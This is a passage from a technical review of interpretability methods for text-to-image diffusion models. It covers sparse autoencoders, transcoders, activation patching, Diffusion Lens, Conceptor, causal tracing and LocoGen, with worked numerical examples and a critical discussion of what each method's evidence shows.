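To compute a concept direction from labels or prompts, a researcher has to know in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns from a large collection of activations. It learns a dictionary of several thousand vectors that can approximate any activation in the collection as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers call each entry a feature. A feature's vector is the same for every image, but its strength varies with the image and the position within it, and is zero at most positions.

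A neuron is a single number that a layer computes. The architecture fixes how many neurons there are, and superposition can make one neuron respond to several unrelated things. An SAE can have more features than the activation has dimensions, and each feature's vector can point in any direction. Like SAE features, principal components can be found without labels, but they can't outnumber the dimensions and must be at right angles to each other.

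Nobody decides beforehand what a feature will represent. After training, a person or another model looks at the images that strongly activate the feature and suggests a name for it.

### Encoder, dictionary and loss

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strengths $s$ from an activation $h$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. In *One-Step is Enough*, their study of SDXL Turbo, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues use this version:

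$$s = \text{ReLU}\left(\text{TopK}\left(W^{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}}\right)\right), \qquad h' = W^{\text{dec}} s + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$ are the feature vectors. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero, and ReLU does the same to any negative strength that is left. The two $b$ vectors are learned offsets. In principle, training should minimise

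$$L = \lVert h - h'\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert s\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert s\rVert_0$ is the number of features with a non-zero strength and $\lambda$ is the price of using one more. A count is difficult to optimise, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same. Many SAEs therefore penalise the sum of the strengths. TopK makes a penalty unnecessary, since no activation can use more than $k$ features. Yeung and colleagues use a variant, BatchTopK, that keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch, so a complicated activation can use more features than a simple one.

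Here is a small example with activations of two numbers and three features:

$$f_{\text{dog}} = (1,\,0),\quad f_{\text{ball}} = (0,\,1),\quad f_{\text{night}} = (-0.6,\,-0.8)$$

Let $b_{\text{pre}}$ be (1, 1) and $b_{\text{act}}$ zero, and let the encoder use the same three vectors as the dictionary. To decompose the activation (3.1, 1.4), we first subtract (1, 1), which leaves (2.1, 0.4). The inner products with the three features are 2.1 for dog, 0.4 for ball and −1.58 for night. If $k = 1$, only dog remains, and the decoder returns 2.1 × (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (3.1, 1), with a squared error of 0.16. If $k = 2$, ball also remains and the reconstruction is exact.

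With only one feature, the SAE still reproduces 96.5% of the squared length of (2.1, 0.4). The ball accounts for only the remaining 3.5%, although it might be half of what the user asked for. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has kept everything of interest.

Overlap still causes reading errors, as it did with house, river and snow. For a dog at night, both features have strength 1 but would each read as 0.4. Training can reduce such errors by letting the encoder's weights differ from the dictionary.

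### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

*One-Step is Enough* first appeared in 2024 and was published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Surkov and colleagues describe it as the first use of SAEs to interpret a text-to-image diffusion model. Around the same time, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues reported in a NeurIPS workshop paper, *HSpace Sparse Autoencoders*, that changing one SAE feature at a single denoising step could meaningfully change a diffusion model's output.

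SDXL Turbo's U-Net has eleven transformer blocks where the prompt enters through cross-attention. Surkov and colleagues removed the contribution of each block in turn, looked at the resulting images and chose the four blocks that seemed to matter most. These are down.2.1 in the shrinking half, mid.0 at the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the enlarging half.

They then generated images in one step from 1.5 million captions in LAION-COCO, a public collection of machine-written image descriptions. At each position they recorded what the block adds to the activation, rather than the activation itself, so that the features would reflect that block's work. This gave 16 × 16 vectors per image, or 384 million per block. Each block has its own SAE with 5,120 features, four times the 1,280 numbers in a vector. The best SAEs use up to 160 features at each position, about 3% of the total, but many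 of the published example pictures come from earlier SAEs that were limited to 10.

With that limit of 10, the SAE explained 74% of the variance in down.2.1 and 59% in mid.0. Replacing a block's output with the reconstruction would therefore alter the picture before anyone edited it. To avoid this, Surkov and colleagues leave the original output $\Delta D$ in place and add the feature's vector to it:

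$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + A_{ij}\, f$$

This is the steering rule with a strength $A_{ij}$ that can differ between positions. For example, a user can paint over a cat's face and give only the face a tiger's stripes.

To see what the blocks do, they compared their features in several ways:

| Block | Apparent role | Similarity of a feature's images | The same for neurons | Texture score | Colour spread | Pixel change inside / outside the active area |
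|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 86.2 | 128.9 / 105.6 |
| mid.0 | Unclear | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 84.7 | 59.9 / 29.8 |
| up.0.0 | Detail | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 86.3 | 88.6 / 37.1 |
| up.0.1 | Style | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 73.8 | 98.9 / 34.7 |

The similarity columns and the colour spread are both correlational. The similarity columns give the average CLIP similarity between images in which a feature or neuron is strongly active, and random images score 0.57. Features score higher than neurons in every block, but only slightly at the bottleneck. The colour spread measures how much colours vary within the areas where a feature is active. It is lowest in up.0.1, as expected if features there respond to colour.

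The other two measures come from interventions. For the texture score, Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt, switched on one feature in place of the block's normal output, and used CLIP to compare the picture with the word "texture". The up.0.1 features scored 0.20, more than photographs of real textures (0.18). For the last column they strengthened features on images that already contained them. Features in the enlarging half mostly changed the area where they were active, while those in down.2.1 changed nearly the whole picture. (The caption of the original table has inside and outside the other way round, but the accompanying text agrees with the order here.)

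Removing down.2.1 altered the size, orientation and framing of objects, and removing up.0.1 took away most colours and textures. Users of SDXL already knew these as the "composition" and "style" blocks, but the names are loose. In the conference slides for *One-Step is Enough*, the role of down.2.1 is to change the style or add an object. The mid.0 block has no good name. Its features often depend on position, such as the lower right part of a face, and switching them on or off has subtle effects.

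### RIEBench: moving features from one run to another

Surkov and colleagues also built RIEBench, a test that does not require anyone to name a feature. It runs the model from the same starting noise on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". A segmentation model outlines the bunny and the pig. The test then generates the bunny again, adding some of the pig's features and subtracting some of the bunny's.

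To decide which features to move, the program compares their share of the total strength inside the two outlines:

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}$$

Suppose a feature for snouts makes up 6% of the strength in the pig and none in the bunny, so it gets a score of 0.06 and moves early. A feature for big eyes makes up 4% in both, so it gets a score of 0 and stays where it is.

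A good edit should bring the picture closer to the new prompt without changing more than necessary. RIEBench measures closeness to the prompt with CLIP and the amount of change with LPIPS, which uses an image recognition network to estimate how different two pictures look. Surkov and colleagues compared SAE features with two alternatives on 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories. One alternative adjusts individual neurons, and each block has 51,200 of them. The other is plain activation steering, which turns a bunny into a pig by adding the pig's whole activation and subtracting the bunny's.

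For the same amount of change to the picture, edits made with SAE features matched the new prompt more closely than either alternative in eight of the nine categories. The exception was deleting an object. Edits meant to remove a laptop from a table, for example, tended to move it elsewhere in the picture.

Plain steering was still highly effective. As one moves more SAE features at normal strength, the result approaches that of steering, because the features sum to the original activation apart from the reconstruction error. The benefit of the SAE is that one can move only a few of them.

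RIEBench provides good evidence that SAE features carry visual content that can be transferred to another image, but it doesn't test how well the features work without a second run to copy from. Surkov and colleagues also checked the pairs by hand and kept only those where both images showed the relevant content and the outlines were correct. The results therefore apply to edits the model can already produce from a prompt.

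The edits drew mainly on up.0.1 for colour, material, background and style, and on up.0.0 for everything else. They rarely used down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because it had large effects elsewhere. The test's design may partly explain this. If two prompts lead to similar compositions, the composition features have similar shares in both runs and score close to zero.

The features also worked without retraining in SDXL Turbo with four steps and in ordinary SDXL with 20 or more. In SDXL, which uses classifier-free guidance, adding a tiger-texture feature to both the prompted and unprompted runs had no visible effect, even at double strength. Adding it to only the prompted run worked, and also subtracting it from the unprompted run worked best. This fits the guidance formula, in which shifting the prompted prediction by $\delta$ and the unprompted prediction by $-\delta$ moves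 the combined prediction by $(2\gamma - 1)\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the guidance scale, or by $15\delta$ when $\gamma = 8$.

### Dead features in Flux

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, applied the method to FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. They trained the SAEs on the activation itself instead of what one block adds to it, and at first more than 99% of the features were dead (almost never active). An extra loss term for reviving dead features had helped the SAEs for SDXL Turbo end up with none, but a similar term was not enough in Flux.

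The cause seems to be that a few dozen directions contain most of the variance in Flux's activations. If one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1, an SAE can ignore the second and lose only 1% of the total, so training puts nearly all the features in the high-variance directions. Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations so that every principal component had the same variance. After that, fewer than 30% of the features were dead.

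An ITDA dictionary takes less compute to build than an SAE, and its entries are actual activations. The program goes through the data and adds an activation whenever the existing entries reconstruct it badly. This takes minutes, and in tests at similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than an SAE.

To compare SAE and ITDA features, the researchers had a Gemini model describe the images in which a feature was strong and then decide whether other images fitted the description. The two kinds of feature scored about the same, and both scored higher than neurons, although a few neurons scored very high. When the researchers looked at the features themselves, they found that SAE features tended to represent objects such as hats or faces, while ITDA features tended to represent colours, textures or regions of the picture. The scores did not reflect this difference.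 All of this evidence is correlational because it concerns which images go with a feature, and the automatic descriptions can be wrong.

Shabalin and colleagues show example pictures from their steering experiments but don't report success rates. Adding a feature often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt was already related to it. A feature for anime changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for a prompt like "A person". Subtracting features removed only small details. They suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect when it doesn't match what the earlier layers have produced. If so, a feature that does nothing on one prompt may still affect others, so steering tests should include several kinds of prompt.

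### Which layers can tell a Persian cat from a Samoyed

SAEs can also help compare layers. In *Revelio* (ICCV 2025), Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram added some noise to photographs and passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt. They averaged the activations over all positions and trained SAEs with 32 active features on the averages, so each feature describes a whole photograph rather than a place in it.

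On photographs of cats and dogs, the features at the bottleneck grouped animals with similar positions in the frame. Features from a layer in the enlarging half, called up_ft1, often corresponded to a single breed, and features from the next stage often corresponded to textures such as grass. On Caltech-101, a collection of images of very different objects such as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck features matched the categories best. The most informative layer therefore depends on the distinction being studied.

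Kim and colleagues measured how well features match categories by the standard deviation of the class labels among a feature's top ten images. This is an odd choice if the labels are just breed numbers, because ten photographs split evenly between breeds 1 and 2 would look much purer than ten split evenly between breeds 1 and 30, although both groups are equally mixed. A second test avoids this problem by using small classifiers to identify the breed. They were correct 88.6% of the time from up_ft1 and 70.0% from the bottleneck.

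Both tests are correlational. They show what information a layer contains when the model receives a photograph, but Kim and colleagues did not change any feature to see whether the model uses it to draw a Samoyed.

### Tracing links between features

An SAE describes activations at one point in the network and doesn't show what made a feature active. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, addressed this in FLUX.1-schnell with transcoders, another method from research on language models. A transcoder has the same two layers as an SAE but a different task. An SAE receives an activation and has to return the same activation. A transcoder receives the input of one of the network's MLPs (small networks that process each position separately) and has to predict the MLP's output:

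$$\text{TC}(x) = W^{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}) + b^{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

A transcoder can replace an MLP, which makes it possible to follow how earlier features affect later ones. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for each of the text and image streams in 16 blocks, with 49,152 features each. They also gave each transcoder the current denoising step as an input, as *TIDE* does with its SAEs for diffusion transformers. With the same number of active features, the transcoders were about as accurate as SAEs or more accurate.

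To trace a feature, the program takes one prompt and one step and fixes the attention weights and scaling factors at the values from that run. The remaining operations between features are additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The value of the later feature, before ReLU, is then a sum:

$$h^* = b + \sum_i z_i w_i + \text{errors} + \text{inputs}$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of an earlier feature and $w_i$ is the weight of its effect on the later one. For example, with the prompt "a white stop sign", the later feature might represent red in the image. Suppose a feature for the words "stop sign" has strength 2 and weight 1.5, a feature for "white" has strength 1 and weight −1, and everything else adds 0.5. The total is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5, so the red feature is active. Without the contribution from "stop sign", the total would be −0.5, and ReLU would set the red feature to 0.

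The result is a graph of features and the links between them. In the pruned graphs for image features, the earlier features account for 46% of the later feature's value and error terms for 30%, so a graph leaves out much of the computation. A graph is also only a hypothesis about the final image, because the frozen attention and the 41 later blocks that the graphs leave out may change the outcome. Mazur and colleagues tested their hypotheses by multiplying a feature's strength by a number $\alpha$ while the model generated an image. They call this suppression when $\alpha$ is negative. Setting $\alpha = 0$ would remove the feature, but they mostly used values between −15 and −80, which push hard in the opposite direction.

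**Features that shape a concept from outside its words.** For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", some text features were active on the words "baseball bat". The graph also contained influential features that respond to related words such as "batter", "hand" and "glove". In 87.5% of 48 images, suppressing these context features left an object that was shaped like a bat but no longer recognisable as one. Suppressing the features for "baseball bat" had this effect in 27.1% of images, and more often replaced or removed the object. Suppressing both groups left a recognisable bat in 2.1%.

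The annotators didn't know which edit they were looking at. A vision-language model gave different results on the same images because it still labeled many of the plain sticks as bats. By its labels, suppressing the context features had the expected effect in only 37.5% of cases, though this was still more often than suppressing the features of the words themselves. The measured size of the effect therefore depends a lot on who or what judges whether an object is a baseball bat.

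**Features that hold back a rival.** In the graph for cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that was most active on the word "dog" and had many negative links. They suspected that it keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. Each of their tests on dog prompts used 36 images:

| Edit | $\alpha$ | Images with a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the suspected suppressor | −60 | 0 |
| Suppress the dog features | −60 | 1 |
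| Suppress the dog features and reverse the suppressor | −20 and −30 | 13 |

Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog from 29 of the images, but a cat replaced it in only one. The combination worked far better, though Mazur and colleagues point out that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the combination also suppressed the dog features less strongly. Suppression at −60 may damage the picture too much for any animal to appear. A test with the dog features alone at −20 would have settled this.

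**A test with equal numbers of features.** A graph suggests several features to change, so it might do well simply because it changes more. Mazur and colleagues therefore compared ways of choosing exactly four features, to help Flux draw things in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign. The first feature was always the one for red, and only the choice of the other three varied. Each row covers 240 images:

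| How they chose the other three features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit at all | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Strongest on the words of the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows is not statistically significant. The graph's features destroyed fewer objects, but by the vision-language model's labels that difference was not significant either. Thirty of the roughly 33 objects they destroyed came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry. When the researchers repeated the comparison on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with only the vision-language model as judge, the graph did better on both measures.

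The graphs came from an exploratory search through roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they show what tracing can find but not how often it succeeds. The timing of the edits also matters. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two of four steps removed the cat in 72% of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. This fits the finding in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) that composition forms before style.

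One of the failures best shows that a feature can correlate with a concept and still have little effect on the image. Flux tends to draw a cat when the prompt is "a room without a cat". Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that seemed to represent negation, since it was active on "without" and on words such as "empty". Amplifying this feature and others like it raised the share of images without a cat only from 8.75% to 12.5%, whereas suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images.

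## Locating a concept in the text encoder or the image network

Information that a researcher can read from a layer may have little effect on the picture, as with the negation feature in Flux. Finding where a concept can be read is detection, while localisation, in the stricter sense, means finding the places that the concept's appearance in the image depends on. In practice, usage is looser. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, counts a component as a location if the information there is either especially easy to decode or especially influential.

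Suppose each layer of a ten-layer network adds something to the activation and passes on the total. Layer 3 adds "river", and layer 4 uses it to draw a river. A probe may still find "river" at layer 9, but removing it there would leave the river in the picture.

*TIDE* detects each target by averaging the activations of 1,000 images at the second-to-last layer of a diffusion transformer, then finding the image positions that best match the average. The matches include eagles' beaks and shadows. The information is therefore available near the end of the network, but an earlier layer may have produced it, and the test doesn't show whether the last layer depends on it.

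### Copying one layer's output into another run

Activation patching is the standard test of dependence. Take the prompts "a red house by a river" and "a blue house by a river", which differ in one word:

1. Run the model on both prompts from the same starting noise and save both images.
2. During the blue run, record the output of the layer under test at each denoising step.
3. Run the red prompt again from the same noise, but replace that layer's output with the recording. The other layers work as usual.
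4. Check whether the house has turned blue, then repeat the test for the other layers.

Chen and colleagues score each layer $l$ by how close the patched image comes to the image from the second prompt:

$$C(l) = 1 - \text{LPIPS}\left(x_l^{\text{patched}},\, x^{\text{target}}\right)$$

Suppose the original red and blue images are 0.40 apart on LPIPS. Patching layer 5 reduces the distance to 0.38, and patching layer 12 reduces it to 0.10. The score is one minus the distance, so the layers score 0.62 and 0.90. A patch with no effect would score 0.60, so layer 5 carries little of the difference between the images and layer 12 carries far more.

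The shared noise keeps the two houses in roughly the same position and shape. Without it, the patch would also carry over a different layout. Even with shared noise, if the blue house happens to come with a darker sky, the patch may darken the sky too, and this will improve its LPIPS score.

Chen and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differed in gender or race, and patched only the image positions early in the run. In both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, patching a few of the layers had more effect than patching the others.

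Researchers can use a patch to add a concept or to remove one, and the two tests can disagree about where the concept is. Suppose layers 6 and 9 can each make a house blue on its own. Copying the blue version of either layer into a run for "a house" would produce a blue house, so the adding test would find two locations. Replacing only layer 6 in the blue run with its plain version would change nothing, because layer 9 still supplies the colour, so the removal test would find no location. If the model instead needs both layers, neither can add the colour alone, but replacing either removes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that transformers can hold the same information in many components, so this kind of disagreement is likely in real models.

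### Pictures from an unfinished text embedding

The image network normally receives only the output of the text encoder's last layer. *Diffusion Lens* (Toker, Orgad and colleagues, 2024) takes the output of an earlier layer, applies the encoder's final normalisation step, and gives the result to the image network in place of the finished text embedding. The resulting image shows what the network can generate from that layer's output.

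They tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses OpenCLIP, and DeepFloyd, an open model that uses T5. They generated images from every fourth encoder layer, with four seeds per prompt. People and GPT-4V answered roughly 66,560 questions about the images. The main analysis covers only prompts that the model rendered correctly from the finished embedding.

In DeepFloyd, single objects usually became recognisable between layers 4 and 16, and objects with a specified colour between layers 16 and 20. Prompts for two objects with different colours often needed layers 20 to 24. Earlier layers tended to produce the requested elements but arrange them incorrectly. For "a cake on a cloud", layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, layer 20 gave a cake with clouds for frosting, and only the final layer put the cake on the cloud.

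Familiar animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8, whereas rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. With T5, the images often showed an unspecified animal first, then a mammal, then the right species. With OpenCLIP, the first meaningful image was usually already close to the final animal. Images of celebrities showed a general human form first and a recognisable face last.

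The method can also help explain failures. For simple prompts with a colour or a spatial relation, about 80% of the failed images had a correct version at an earlier layer, so the encoder had lost information in later layers. This seldom happened with rare animals and famous people, which suggests that the encoder never had the information. For "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. Toker and colleagues suspect that the common phrase "black bear" is responsible.

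Diffusion Lens avoids some weaknesses of probes, which can memorise their training examples and need labels for every property. However, the image network was trained on finished embeddings, so if the image from layer 4 shows no kangaroo, the information may be missing or may be in a form the network can't use. Diffusion Lens is also still a form of detection. In ordinary generation the image network never receives an intermediate layer's output, so a kangaroo in the image from layer 8 doesn't show that the model depends on layer 8.

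Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, but to do more than detect a concept, they would still have to change a feature and regenerate the image.

### Rewriting a concept as a list of words

Conceptor, the method that Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, works at the input of the text encoder. The encoder starts by looking up a fixed vector, the word embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Conceptor builds an artificial word out of these vectors:

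$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i w_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

As a made-up example, the recipe for "crane" might be 0.7 × "machine" + 0.3 × "stork". To find the real weights, Chefer and colleagues generate 100 images of a concept with Stable Diffusion and add noise to them. A small network then gives a weight to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the weighted sum forms an artificial word. They train this network until Stable Diffusion can remove the noise well with the artificial word as its prompt. A second loss term favours weights concentrated on a few tokens, and the final recipe keeps the top 50.

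Changing one ingredient's weight and generating the image again shows what that ingredient does. Lowering "stork" in the recipe for "crane" changed the structure of the construction crane in the picture, although the picture contained no bird. The model seems to take the object's look from the machine and some of its shape from the bird. For "date", both meanings also affected a single object, while the two meanings of "big apple" appeared as separate things, an apple and New York City.

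Other recipes contained associations that the prompt didn't mention. The ingredient "nerdy" affected a professor's baldness, glasses and suit, and the library in the background. Removing "Trump" from one picture of a president left a man who looked like Obama. In a picture for "painter", removing "Monet" made the painting disappear.

Across 188 concepts, the recipes reproduced the original images more closely than six alternatives did. Their average FID per concept was 109.5, compared with 130.8 for the next best method, which used principal components. This is good evidence that the recipe has much the same effect as the original word, but weaker evidence about how the model processes that word, because two different inputs can lead to similar pictures. Conceptor also doesn't show which layer combines the bird with the machine.

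### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing, a form of activation patching previously used to look for facts in language models. They generated an image from a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", then generated it again with random noise added to the word embeddings for "Van Gogh", which spoiled the style. They then repeated the noisy run, replacing one layer's output at every denoising step with its output from the original run. If the style came back, they called the layer causal. They used CLIP to judge how well the image matched the prompt, with a threshold set from people's ratings.

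Many layers in Stable Diffusion's U-Net could restore the image, especially in the upsampling half, and which layers could do so varied somewhat by attribute. The first self-attention layer, where image positions exchange information, could restore style but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, mattered surprisingly little, except for one in the middle that could restore actions.

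In the CLIP text encoder, causal tracing found the same single causal location for every attribute, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the words in question. This can be consistent with Diffusion Lens, which found that details develop over many encoder layers. Restoring the first layer gives all the later layers a good signal, so they can still add the details, whereas restoring layer 10 doesn't help the layers before it. Causal tracing may therefore favour early layers even if much of the relevant knowledge is added later.

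The U-Net results need similar caution. In an additional experiment, Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole text embedding, and restoring certain U-Net layers still brought back something close to the original picture. The restored activations came from a run with the intact prompt, so they could already contain much of the picture. A layer that can restore Van Gogh's style may only be passing on what was computed elsewhere.

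### Changing the prompt in only a few layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, again found a single causal location in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in DeepFloyd or in SDXL, which combines two text encoders. In the U-Nets, about 5% of SDXL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strong causal layer.

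LocoGen is a removal test for finding which cross-attention layers control a concept. Most layers receive the normal prompt, "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a few adjacent layers receive "a house in the style of a painting". If Van Gogh's style disappears, those few layers control it. LocoGen tries every group of adjacent layers of a given size. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 68 possible groups of three.

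The table shows where the best group starts, counting only cross-attention layers. The groups contain two to five layers.

| Model | Objects | Styles | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 | Layer 7 |
| SDXL | Layer 15 | Layer 45 | Layer 45 |
| DeepFloyd | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Layer 6 or 12 in two examples |

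Five people compared 132 pairs of images from before and after the change and confirmed that it had affected the intended attribute in 92.6% of cases.

LocoGen is consistent with the 2023 finding that the U-Net's causal layers are spread out. Causal tracing identifies layers that can restore a concept, and many can do this if they carry the result forward. LocoGen is used to find the layers that have to read the concept from the prompt, which may be few.

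The SDXL result also agrees roughly with the study of SDXL Turbo's features. Prakash and colleagues count 24 of these layers in the shrinking half, 10 in the middle and 36 in the enlarging half. If LocoGen numbers them in the order the network runs them, the object layers are in the shrinking half and the style layers in the enlarging half, where Surkov and colleagues found the composition and style blocks respectively. In the smaller Stable Diffusion models, the groups are so close together that the differences may not mean much.

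"Fact" has a narrow meaning here. One test gives most U-Net layers the prompt "the President of the United States" and a few layers the prompt "Joe Biden", then checks whether Biden appears. This can show which layers use the prompt to determine who appears in the picture. The association between the office and Biden could be stored elsewhere, such as in the text encoder, and the test would give the same result.

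OpenJourney, a model fine-tuned on images from the commercial generator Midjourney, has the same concept locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture matters more than the training data. But OpenJourney may have inherited these locations from the trained model it was fine-tuned from. Two models with the same architecture, trained separately from scratch, would make a better comparison.

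In DeepFloyd, the layer at which an edit works depends on the fact, so it is misleading to speak of "the layer for facts". Changing the prompt starting at layer 6 worked for the British monarch, while the US president needed layer 12. The best location for the spectacles edit of Prakash and colleagues also varied with the prompt. An average over many prompts can show a clear peak even when that peak doesn't fit every prompt.

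### Locations in diffusion transformers

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied the open models PixArt-α (28 blocks), Flux (57 blocks) and SANA (10 blocks). They wrote prompts for artistic styles, celebrities, unsafe content, copyrighted characters, landmarks and animals. They paired a prompt such as "the Batman walking through a desert" with a neutral one, "a character walking through a desert".

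Testing each possible group of blocks is slow, so they first estimate which blocks matter by measuring how much a text token contributes to each image position:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \left\lVert \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_j W^{h}_o \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the weight that image position $i$ gives to text token $j$ in attention head $h$ (a block runs several attention operations, or heads, in parallel). The vector $v^h_j W^h_o$ is what the token would add at a weight of 1. With one head, a token with weight 0.6 and a vector of length 1 contributes 0.6, while a token with weight 0.2 and a vector of length 5 contributes 1.0. A map of attention weights alone would rank the first token higher, even though the second contributes more.

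They average this number over positions, prompts and seeds and select the blocks where it is highest. This average measures only the flow of information, so they then test the chosen blocks as LocoGen does, by giving them the neutral prompt. Flux rewrites the text vectors in every block, so there the test takes two runs, and they copy the text vectors from the neutral run into the chosen blocks of the other run.

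In PixArt-α, changing the text in four blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically required changes in six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's in about twelve, which is more than 40% of the network. In Flux, copyrighted characters, celebrities and landmarks disappeared after changes to relatively few blocks, while animals were harder to remove. SANA concentrated most kinds of content in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely.

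"Objects" may be too broad a category to have one location. Batman and a panther are both objects by the U-Net studies' definition, but they behave differently in Flux. This may be because Batman's distinctive appearance depends on his name, while the model can partly recover a panther from the rest of the scene or from a few blocks that still receive the word. Zarei and colleagues didn't test facts such as who holds an office, so their study can't be compared with the U-Net results on facts.

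To check the shortcut, they compared it with a search through all groups of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α. The best group reduced CSD, a measure of stylistic similarity, from 0.848 to 0.767. The six blocks chosen by the shortcut reduced it to 0.778, which is 86% of that reduction, with about one twenty-eighth of the computation. But the slower search isn't a perfect standard, because it tries only neighbouring blocks.

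Chen and colleagues patch FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 by copying vectors at image positions, so their test can find a layer that processes an attribute after it has passed from the text to the image positions. Zarei and colleagues change the text instead, which finds the blocks where the attribute enters. A block could therefore score high on one test and low on the other without either result being wrong.

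### Does a successful edit show where the model stores a concept?

Many of these studies go on to edit the layers they find, and treat a successful edit as evidence that the model stores the concept there. In 2023, Basu and colleagues changed one weight matrix in the first self-attention layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Their method chooses a new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W'\rVert^2$$

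where $W'$ is the old matrix, $k_i$ is the vector that reaches it for "Van Gogh", and $v_i$ is the output it used to give for "painting". The second term keeps the new matrix close to the old one. If all of these were single numbers, with $W' = 2$, $k = 1$, $v = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution would be

$$W = \frac{\lambda W' + kv}{\lambda + k^2} = \frac{0.2 + 0.5}{1.1} \approx 0.64$$

The output for "Van Gogh" drops from 2 to 0.64, close to the output for "painting". The edit takes less than a second and removes styles and objects about as well as much slower methods.

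The objection is that this calculation only makes the encoder treat one name like another, and doesn't involve brushstrokes or swirling skies. The U-Net weights that produce Van Gogh's style could be untouched even if the edit succeeds, since an edit can work at any point that the information has to pass through.

Still, the choice of layer clearly matters. An edit that worked in one of the text encoder's self-attention layers failed in each of the other eleven. In the U-Net, Basu and colleagues got better results in 2024 by editing only the layers that LocoGen had found than by editing every layer. Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned only five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks to remove each of 30 artists' styles. This worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole network and did less damage to related content. It would be hard to explain why such small, targeted edits work so well if the locations were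 meaningless.

The layers control whether the concept reaches the picture, but they don't necessarily store it. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, editing either the first layer of the text encoder or a few cross-attention layers in the U-Net can remove Van Gogh's style. If a successful edit showed where the style was stored, it would have to be stored in both places, so neither edit could identify a single location.

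A failed edit is also weak evidence that a concept is absent from the edited layers. Basu and colleagues used LocoGen to find layers in DeepFloyd that controlled particular concepts, but edits to those layers didn't work well. They attribute this to the editing method, which changes only the layers' response to the last token of a name. In CLIP, that token can collect information from all the words before it. DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5, passes information in both directions, so later tokens also carry part of the concept, and the edit misses them.

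To support the claim that the edited layer stores a style, researchers would have to show that the model can't produce the style without that layer, even from a prompt that describes the style without naming the artist.

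## Why the meaning of a visual feature is hard to establish

A researcher who labels a feature "formal dresses" is making a claim about every image on which the feature is active, including images nobody has looked at. Such claims are hard to establish because visual features come without words, and the images that activate a feature most strongly usually fit several labels. Which features exist also depends on how researchers trained the dictionary, and a concept can take one form early in denoising and another later.

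### A feature comes without words

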